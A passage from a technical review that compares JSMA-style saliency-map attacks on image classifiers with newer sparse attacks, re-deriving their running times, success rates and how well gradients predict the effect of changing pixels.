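Common implementations compute more gradients than the score requires. CleverHans computes a gradient for each class and adds up all but the target's. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.jsma*, part of a security toolbox for Huawei's deep learning framework, also computes the full Jacobian but uses only the target's row and the sum of the others. adversarial-attacks-pytorch, another attack library, runs one backward pass per class and subtracts the target's gradient from the total. These programs compute five times as many gradients as necessary with ten classes,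 and 500 times as many with 1,000 classes. Removing the extra gradients would reduce running time by a smaller factor, because a graphics card can run some of this work in parallel and the other costs remain.

### An early attempt to shorten the search

Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, described a website that lets visitors attack a digit classifier and see the result. JSMA was too slow for the site, and they identified the pair search as its slowest step. Their faster version, FJSMA, requires one pixel in each pair to be among the top $k$ by the target's gradient, while the other can be any pixel.

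They ran both attacks on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with $k$ between 10% and 30% of the pixels. The table shows the success rate and the time per successful example for four budgets.

| Attack | 10% budget | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 65.8%, 0.606 s | 82.4%, 0.745 s | 86.7%, 0.807 s | 87.9%, 0.803 s |
| FJSMA, $k$ = 10% | 58.3%, 0.411 s | 77.7%, 0.468 s | 82.3%, 0.490 s | 82.6%, 0.485 s |
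| FJSMA, $k$ = 30% | 63.8%, 0.415 s | 84.4%, 0.464 s | 89.6%, 0.490 s | 90.1%, 0.485 s |

FJSMA was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as JSMA, somewhat less than the doubling claimed in Norton and Qi's abstract. With $k$ at 30% and a budget of at least 15%, it also succeeded slightly more often than JSMA's full search, which is possible because both searches are greedy.

Raising $k$ from 10% to 30% triples the number of pairs FJSMA searches, but its running time hardly changed, so the pair search must have been a small part of the total. The number of pairs alone doesn't easily explain the gap in running time between FJSMA and JSMA, and the two programs may have differed in other ways.

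### Fewer steps on digits

Combey and colleagues timed the targeted attacks on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, running the attempts one at a time on a server with an Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics card. They attribute the speed gains of WJSMA and TJSMA to taking fewer steps, each of which needs only a few extra multiplications for the weights.

The L0 results can be used to check the running times. Each step changes two components, so the number of steps per attempt is about half the average L0 distance, counting failures at the cap of 112. The time per step assumes nine attempts for each image, or 9,000 in total.

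| | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 3,964 s | 3,092 s | 2,797 s |
| Measured speed gain over JSMA | – | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Estimated steps per attempt | 26.6 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Speed gain expected from steps | – | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Estimated time per step | 16.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 17.0 ms |

All three attacks take nearly the same time per step, so the number of steps explains almost all of the gain in speed. This count has to include failed attempts, because the averages over successful attempts alone would predict gains of only 1.17 and 1.26.

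The small remaining difference probably comes from an extra round at the end of each successful attack. The CleverHans code, on which all three programs are based, computes the gradients and scores in each round before checking whether the image has already reached the target, so the last round changes nothing. With these rounds counted, each attack takes between 16.0 and 16.3 milliseconds per round. This estimate is approximate because the step counts come from the whole test set and the times from its first 1,000 images.

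The speed advantage disappeared when Combey and colleagues attacked the images in batches of 1,000. All three attacks then took about 250 seconds. A batch keeps running until its last image finishes, and even TJSMA fails on about 13 of every 1,000 attempts, so nearly every batch runs all 56 steps.

Batches were still 11 to 16 times as fast as single attempts. If the 9,000 attempts ran as nine batches of 56 rounds, each round took about half a second, or 0.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 16 milliseconds for an image run alone. Most of the time in the single runs therefore went to overhead that a batch can share between images. Removing finished images from the batch could restore the advantage of the weighted attacks, because TJSMA would then process about a third as many images over the whole run, and JSMA about half as many.

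The attacks took much longer on colour photographs. For one CIFAR-10 image and all nine wrong classes, the new attacks needed 100 seconds when run one class at a time and 25 seconds as a batch, so a single attempt took about 11 seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds on MNIST. The number of steps was similar, so each step took roughly 30 times as long, although there are only 15 times as many pairs. The CIFAR-10 classifier is also a deeper network, so its gradients take longer to compute.

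### A fivefold gain that steps do not explain

The same check gives a different result for the attacks without a target class. Combey and colleagues timed five of these attacks on traffic signs. The estimates in the table assume that the attacks ran on 959 images, the number implied by the published success rates.

| Attack | Total time | Estimated steps per attempt | Estimated time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
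| NT-JSMA | 3,604 s | 14.3 | 263 ms |
| NT-WJSMA | 760 s | 11.0 | 72 ms |
| NT-TJSMA | 660 s | 9.4 | 73 ms |
| M-JSMA | 7,470 s | 10.2 | 762 ms |
| M-WJSMA | 6,302 s | 8.1 | 815 ms |

NT-WJSMA was 4.7 times as fast as NT-JSMA, and NT-TJSMA was 5.5 times as fast. Taking fewer steps accounts for factors of only 1.3 and 1.5, respectively. The rest comes from the time per step, which was about 3.6 times as long for NT-JSMA as for the weighted versions, even though NT-JSMA's score requires slightly less arithmetic. At 72 milliseconds per step, NT-JSMA would have finished in about 1,000 seconds.

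Combey and colleagues say that NT-TJSMA is faster than NT-WJSMA because it takes fewer steps, and that both take about the same time per step, which agrees with the estimates. They don't explain why NT-JSMA was so slow, but they wrote their own version of it, which may be inefficient. The documentation of *probabilistic jsma* lists settings that could also affect the time, including the batch size and the choice between logits and probabilities, but it doesn't say which settings the timed runs used.

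Alternatively, NT-JSMA's loop may have kept running after an attack succeeded, without changing the image further. If every image went through all 56 rounds, each round took 67 milliseconds, compared with 66 milliseconds for NT-WJSMA and NT-TJSMA when the extra round after a success is counted. The match may be a coincidence. The documented non-stop mode would not explain NT-JSMA's extra rounds, because an attack in that mode keeps changing components up to the limit, and NT-JSMA's successful attempts changed only 20.66 components on average.

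The maximal attacks do not show this anomaly. M-WJSMA was 1.19 times as fast as M-JSMA, slightly less than the 1.27 expected from its smaller number of steps. Each maximal step took about 11 times as long as a step of NT-WJSMA, although a maximal attack scores 43 times as many pairs. If both programs compute all 43 gradients and differ only in the pair search, one search takes roughly 17 milliseconds and the rest of the step about 55. This again suggests that the pair search was not the part that took the most time on small images.

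### FastJSMA

FastJSMA, a non-targeted attack that Gao and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the Jacobian with two gradients and changes one pixel at a time. Each is the gradient of a loss function $L$, which measures the difference between the classifier's output $f(x)$ and an invented label. Let $c$ be the class the classifier predicts for the original image, and $K$ the number of classes.

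The suppression gradient $g^-$ uses a label equal to the classifier's own output, except that the entry for class $c$ is lower by 1. The attack can also choose an "attempt" class $a$ and raise its entry by $\sqrt{K}$. The excitation gradient $g^+$ uses a label that lowers the entry for $c$ by 1 and raises every other entry by 1. FastJSMA divides each gradient by its mean absolute value and combines them:

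$$G = \frac{g^+}{\operatorname{mean}|g^+|} + K\,\frac{g^-}{\operatorname{mean}|g^-|}.$$

A threshold then removes pixels with little influence, and the attack changes the ones that rank highest.

The attempt class comes from a procedure called class probing.

1. List the most probable wrong classes, normally about $\sqrt{K}$ of them.
2. Run the attack with the first one as the attempt class.
3. Stop if the classifier gives any wrong answer. Otherwise, try the next class on the list.
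4. If every attempt fails, run the attack once more without an attempt class.

Gao and colleagues compared WJSMA, non-targeted JSMA, FastJSMA and a random choice of pixels in their eight-pixel test. The JSMA versions had four steps, while FastJSMA had eight. Times are averages per image, in microseconds.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 success | CIFAR-100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
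| Random | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 |
| NT-JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 |
| WJSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 |

FastJSMA was about 35 times as fast as NT-JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100, with slightly higher success rates. WJSMA's success rate was 7.6 percentage points above FastJSMA's on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 points above it on CIFAR-100, but WJSMA took 25 and 68 times as long, respectively.

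WJSMA ran only 1.4 times as fast as NT-JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 times as fast on CIFAR-100, far below the fivefold gain reported in 2020. Attacks had at most four steps, so finishing early could save little time, and about half of the attempts failed and presumably used all four.

On ImageNet, FastJSMA succeeded on 54.89% of the 50,000 validation images, taking 7,908 microseconds per image, while random changes succeeded on 2.97%. The limit was 196 changed pixels per image. Gao and colleagues describe this as about 0.78% of the image, the same share as on CIFAR, but 196 of 50,176 pixels is 0.39%.

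### What the two gradients compute

FastJSMA and JSMA can rank the same pixels differently, because JSMA multiplies two effects and rejects pairs that fail its sign conditions, while FastJSMA adds two gradients. Gao and colleagues nevertheless call their formulation "mathematically equivalent" to JSMA's saliency calculation.

The paper doesn't name the loss function. If it is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, the suppression gradient has a simple form. Let the label entries be $\hat{y}_k$, held constant, and let $f(x)$ be the probabilities. Then

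$$\nabla L = -\sum_k \hat{y}_k \nabla \log F_k.$$

Without an attempt class, the label is $F_k$ for every class, minus 1 for class $c$. The part with $F_k$ contributes nothing, because $\sum_k F_k \nabla \log F_k = \sum_k \nabla F_k = 0$. This leaves

$$g^- = \nabla \log F_c.$$

NT-JSMA with probabilities ranks components in the same order as the gradient of the current class's log-probability. Like FastJSMA, it needs only one backward pass and no pair search, so a direct implementation should take about as long per step as FastJSMA.

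With an attempt class, the same calculation gives

$$g^- = \nabla \log F_c - \sqrt{K}\,\nabla \log F_a.$$

The attempt class $a$ has about three times the weight of the current class on CIFAR-10, ten times on CIFAR-100 and 32 times on ImageNet. Each attempt is therefore close to a targeted attack on $a$, except that it also succeeds if the model predicts any other wrong class.

The excitation gradient becomes $\nabla \log F_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \nabla \log F_k$. It gives every wrong class the same weight, however unlikely the class is, a weakness WJSMA was designed to correct. The factor $K$ in the combined score reduces the effect of this equal weighting by giving the suppression gradient 10 times as much weight on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times as much on ImageNet.

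### How much of the speed gain comes from the method

Gao and colleagues give JSMA's running time as proportional to $M^2 \times N$, where $M$ is the number of pixels and $N$ the number of classes. This assumes that the program computes the full Jacobian and sums the derivatives over the classes again for every pair. If the program instead computes these sums once per component, before the pair search, the time they take is added to the time of the search rather than multiplied by it. If it also uses two backward passes instead of computing the full Jacobian, the number of gradients no longer depends on the number of classes. The $M^2 \times N$ formula does describe a maximal attack with logits that scores every pair for every class.

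The timings also depart from the formula. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and images of the same size, but NT-JSMA took only 5.2 times as long on it. If the time consists of a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of classes, the two measurements imply about 6,300 microseconds plus 550 per class. By this estimate, a version that computes only two gradients would take about 7,400 microseconds on either dataset. FastJSMA's speed advantage would fall from a factor of 35 to about 22 on CIFAR-10, and from 81 to about 10 on CIFAR-100. Two measurements on different classifiers cannot test the assumption behind this estimate, but they suggest that most of the advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from avoiding gradients that JSMA doesn't need.

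Increasing FastJSMA's budget from 2 to 50 pixels raised its success rate from 26.0% to 69.5%, while its time rose only from 318 to 411 microseconds. If the attack changed one pixel per step and computed new gradients each time, the failed attempts alone would increase the number of gradient calculations more than sevenfold at the larger budget. The program may instead choose many pixels from one pair of gradients, or fixed overhead may make up most of the measured time. In the first case, part of the speed gain over NT-JSMA comes from not updating the gradients after each change.

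Class probing has a similarly small effect on the measured time. Raising the maximum number of attempts from 1 to 10 increased the time from 314 to 417 microseconds. The work should have at least tripled according to the published description, because over half of the images still failed and should have gone through every attempt.

FastJSMA's success rate rose from 35.2% with one attempt to 44.7% with ten, so it had to try several classes to match the 43.79% that NT-JSMA reached in a single run. The main CIFAR-10 test allowed ten attempts, enough to try all nine wrong classes, instead of the three that the square-root rule suggests.

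Gao and colleagues also tested each gradient alone on CIFAR-10. The suppression gradient succeeded on 35.75% of images, the excitation gradient on 30.66%, and the two combined on 43.98%. They conclude that lowering the current class matters more than raising the others. But with an attempt class, the suppression gradient also raises that class, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. The single-gradient attacks were also slower than the combined one, at 443 and 432 microseconds against 339, perhaps because they failed more often and so had to try more classes.

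The paper's account of earlier work on speed is also unreliable. It says that a method called "JSMA++" makes the saliency calculation more efficient, but cites a paper on whether adversarial examples transfer between models. Its references for "One-pixel JSMA" and "Adaptive JSMA" are to attacks that do not use saliency maps.

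## Comparison with other few-pixel attacks

Other attacks find small sets of pixels without a saliency map, and some change far fewer pixels than JSMA or its variants. The Carlini-Wagner attack changes fewer pixels but takes dozens of times as long. Current attacks fool the classifier on nearly every image at a pixel budget where WJSMA succeeds on about half, although these figures come from separate tests.

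### Removing changes instead of adding them

JSMA starts with an unaltered image and adds changes, whereas Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by changing the whole image and then removes as many changes as it can.

1. Find a small change to the image that makes the classifier output the target class. The attack does this by minimising the size of the change plus a constant times the target's shortfall. The shortfall is the highest other logit minus the target's logit, or 0 if the target is ahead.
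2. Multiply each component's change by the gradient of the shortfall, to estimate how much that component contributes.
3. Reset the component that contributes least to its original value, and exclude it from later rounds.
4. Repeat with the remaining components until step 1 fails, then return the last successful image.

The attack can change components in either direction and by any amount, but it is slow because each round needs a new optimisation. Combey and colleagues ran it on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images that their classifier classified correctly. They describe this as 1,000 adversarial images, but nine targets per image make 900 attempts, and the reported success rate matches 899 successes out of 900. The TJSMA success rate and L0 distance in the table come from the larger test on 8,381 images.

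| | Carlini-Wagner | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.89% | 96.96% |
| Mean L0, successes | 24.97 | 37.45 |
| Time for one image and nine targets | about 1.5 hours | 100 s |

The Carlini-Wagner attack changed a third fewer components but took about 54 times as long. At that speed, 100 images take about six days. The L0 comparison depends on whether the attack's figure of 24.97 is a number of pixels or channels. Carlini and Wagner normally count whole pixels, and Combey and colleagues do not say whether they switched to channels. If the figure is in pixels, the attack may have changed more components than TJSMA.

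On traffic signs, the non-targeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 97.81% of images and changed 13.56 components on average, but the test took 260,751 seconds, or about three days. M-WJSMA changed two more components on average, but it succeeded more often and ran 41 times as fast. Counting each failure as 112 changed components makes the averages over all attempts almost equal, at 15.7 for Carlini-Wagner and 16.1 for M-WJSMA.

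The speed ratios also depend on settings. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found that most implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack default to 10,000 steps, repeated for several values of the constant. They reduced these defaults to fit a limit of 2,000 passes through the classifier. Combey and colleagues did not test how sparse the Carlini-Wagner attack's changes would be if it ran only as long as TJSMA.

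### The indirect comparison with SparseFool

SparseFool is a non-targeted attack that treats the boundary between classes as locally flat and looks for a sparse change that crosses it. Combey and colleagues did not run it, because they would have had to rewrite it for TensorFlow, the software they used. Instead, they compared its published times on CIFAR-10, 0.34 and 0.69 seconds per image on two networks, with 0.68 seconds for NT-TJSMA on traffic signs.

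The two sets of times come from different images, classifiers and programs, so they show only that the attacks have roughly similar speeds. The figure of 0.68 seconds per success appears to be based on 1,000 attacked images, but the success rates imply 959, which gives 0.71 seconds.

Combey and colleagues also compared their attacks' success rates, which exceeded 99.5%, with SparseFool's on similar digit classifiers. But their attacks had a target class and a cap on changes, while SparseFool had neither. They did not compare the number of changes, which is more informative when nearly every attempt succeeds.

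Direct tests of SparseFool against the original JSMA give very different results. *SparseFool* (2018) reports that its attack's changes on MNIST were 2.9 times as sparse as JSMA's and took less than a quarter of the time. *GreedyFool* (2020) compared the two as non-targeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and both succeeded on every image. JSMA made 18.51 changes on average and SparseFool made 17.29, with a median of 13 for both.

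TJSMA changed about 20% fewer components than JSMA in the 2020 targeted tests. A reduction of that size would be enough to beat SparseFool if the CIFAR-10 result is typical, but far too small if the MNIST result is.

### How researchers measure few-pixel robustness now

The usual measure in 2026 is robust accuracy, the share of all test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack with a fixed pixel budget. A lower figure means a stronger attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes four methods.

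- **Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD)** gives each pixel a continuous weight for being in the changed set, and alternates gradient steps on these weights and on the pixels' colours.
- **Sparse-RS** is a random search that swaps pixels in and out of the changed set, gives new ones random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if it brings the image closer to being misclassified.
- **Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA)**, the current standard, combines two versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.
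- **Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS)**, the paper's new attack, uses the gradient to propose swaps and colours, but like Sparse-RS keeps only improvements.

GRS was stronger than sAA or within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 main tests, using less than half of sAA's maximum computation. The paper does not test any version of JSMA. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) also uses sAA as its standard and includes no JSMA variant.

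Their results show why a defence needs testing with a strong attack. One classifier, trained on examples from a one-step version of sPGD, was 90.4% accurate against that attack but 0% against sAA. Combey and colleagues tested their retrained digit classifiers only with JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA, so the modest protection they measured may not hold against other attacks.

*AttackBench* lists JSMA among its attacks, but its L0 results cover six implementations of five other attacks. Of these, the closest to JSMA is VFGA, a greedy attack by Césaire and colleagues that draws its step sizes at random. The benchmark scores an attack at 100% if it always finds the smallest change that any tested attack found. On CIFAR-10, VFGA scored 80.2%. The top attack, σ-zero, which minimises a smooth approximation of the L0 distance, scored 98.4% but needed 999 backward passes per image, compared with 18 for VFGA.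 On ImageNet, VFGA fooled the model on only 63.6% of images, while σ-zero succeeded on all of them.

The benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes would also penalise inefficient JSMA code. With 1,000 classes, an implementation that runs one backward pass per class would exceed the limit in its second step. The score requires only two backward passes per step, so a more efficient implementation could take over 600 steps.

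An attack that leads under one way of counting changes can do poorly under another. In the 2026 tests, with a budget of five pixels on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, σ-zero left 26.7% of images unbroken, while GRS left 6.0%. σ-zero minimises the number of changed components, but the budget counts whole pixels. JSMA would have the same disadvantage.

### WJSMA and current attacks at eight pixels

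Gao and colleagues' 2025 re-test compared WJSMA only with non-targeted JSMA, FastJSMA and random changes. But the 2026 paper also used a budget of eight pixels, and both studies attacked unprotected ResNet-18-type classifiers on CIFAR-10. Because Gao and colleagues counted all test images, subtracting their success rates from 100% gives robust accuracy.

| Attack | Test | Images still classified correctly |
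|---|---|---|
| NT-JSMA | 2025 | 56.2% |
| FastJSMA | 2025 | 56.0% |
| WJSMA | 2025 | 48.4% |
| sPGD, weaker version | 2026 | 7.6% |
| sPGD, stronger version | 2026 | 1.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 2026 | 1.0% |
| GRS, earlier version | 2026 | 0.7% |
| sAA | 2026 | 0.6% |

The classifiers had different weights, and the attacks used very different amounts of computation. WJSMA took at most four steps, while the current attacks could take 10,000. GRS took about 138 milliseconds per image with a five-pixel budget, roughly 16 times as long as WJSMA, although the two ran on different graphics cards.

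The budgets may also differ in practice, because eight whole pixels contain 24 colour values and the JSMA programs may have changed only eight. The 2025 attacks had average L2 distances between 1.29 and 1.57, which suggest the smaller number. Changing eight values by half their range gives a distance of 1.4, while changing 24 by the same amount gives 2.4.

The difference in counting cannot explain the whole gap, at least for FastJSMA, which left 30.5% of images correctly classified even with 50 changes. Measuring how far WJSMA falls behind would still require a direct test. Neither set of results includes TJSMA or M-WJSMA.

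### How well gradients predict a full pixel change

Every version of JSMA assumes that derivatives at the current image predict what happens when a component moves all the way to its limit. The 2026 paper tested this assumption by stopping a search partway and trying every possible single-pixel addition. For each addition, it compared the gradient's prediction with the actual change in the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. An attack needs to lower this margin.

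The weak correlations mentioned earlier come from this test. They were at most 0.28 on nine attack-resistant CIFAR-10 classifiers, −0.09 on an unprotected one, and near or below zero on ImageNet. The predictions already included the distance each colour value could move, as TJSMA's Taylor estimate does, so using TJSMA does not avoid the weak correlation.

A bound in the paper explains why the errors can be so large. If $v$ is the change to a pixel and $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the pixel moves, then

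$$|\text{actual change} - \text{predicted change}| \le \frac{\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2}{2}.$$

For a step of 0.01 in one component, the bound is $0.00005\lambda$. For a step from 0 to 1, it is $0.5\lambda$, or 10,000 times as large, while the predicted effect is 100 times as large.

JSMA doesn't need accurate predictions for every pixel, as long as the highest-ranked pixels work. The next table shows the average effect of the top 0.1% of pixels on four attack-resistant classifiers. The top 0.1% is about one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image and 50 in an ImageNet photograph.

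| Classifier | Predicted change in margin | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the top-ranked pixels helped the attack, but by at most a fifth of the predicted amount. On ImageNet, changing them hurt the attack on average. This suggests a faster pair search alone would not make JSMA effective on attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers.

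Other measurements are more favourable to JSMA's design. The effect of swapping two pixels had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the true effects of adding one and removing the other. If the same holds for adding two pixels, JSMA introduces little extra error by summing effects over a pair.

The gradient's sign was also somewhat useful for choosing a direction, which matters for M-JSMA and AJSMA. A pixel with three colour channels has eight extreme colours, and the gradient's sign matched the best one in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with 12.5% by chance. If the channels were independent, the sign would be right for about 64% to 71% of them.

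These results come from a different attack, which changes whole pixels, and mostly from classifiers trained to resist attacks. The correlations also cover only images that had survived almost 1,000 steps. Gradients were more useful earlier. On the nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, the search accepted gradient-based swaps 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones just before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often just before step 1,000. JSMA usually takes at most 56 steps, so it may run mostly while gradients are more useful.

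### The cost of accepting every step

JSMA keeps each change even if it moves the image further from the target class. To measure how much this kind of rule weakens an attack, the 2026 paper ran a version of GRS that accepts every proposed swap. The share of images the attack failed to break rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on five ImageNet classifiers. On the unprotected ImageNet classifier, it rose from 3.3% to 27.3%.

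A calculation in the paper shows how much it can help to check each step when gradients carry no information. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack that changes 20 pixels at a time must include at least 10 of them to succeed. An attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, whereas one that starts with no helpful pixels and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, even with random swaps.

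The penalty for JSMA could be smaller or larger than for GRS. JSMA never removes a pixel it has chosen, so a bad step cannot undo an earlier good choice, as a bad swap in GRS can. But harmful pixels also stay, and each one uses up part of the budget.

Gradients may also be better for choosing which pixel changes to remove than which to add, at least on large images. On the four attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a similar estimate to choose which changes to remove, and this may be one reason it finds sparser examples than JSMA.

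JSMA could check its steps with little extra computation, because it already runs the classifier after each change. If the target's probability fell, the attack could undo the change and try the next-best pair, using the gradients it had already computed. The random-step attack by Césaire and colleagues does part of this by comparing several step sizes, but it accepts the best of them even if all make things worse.
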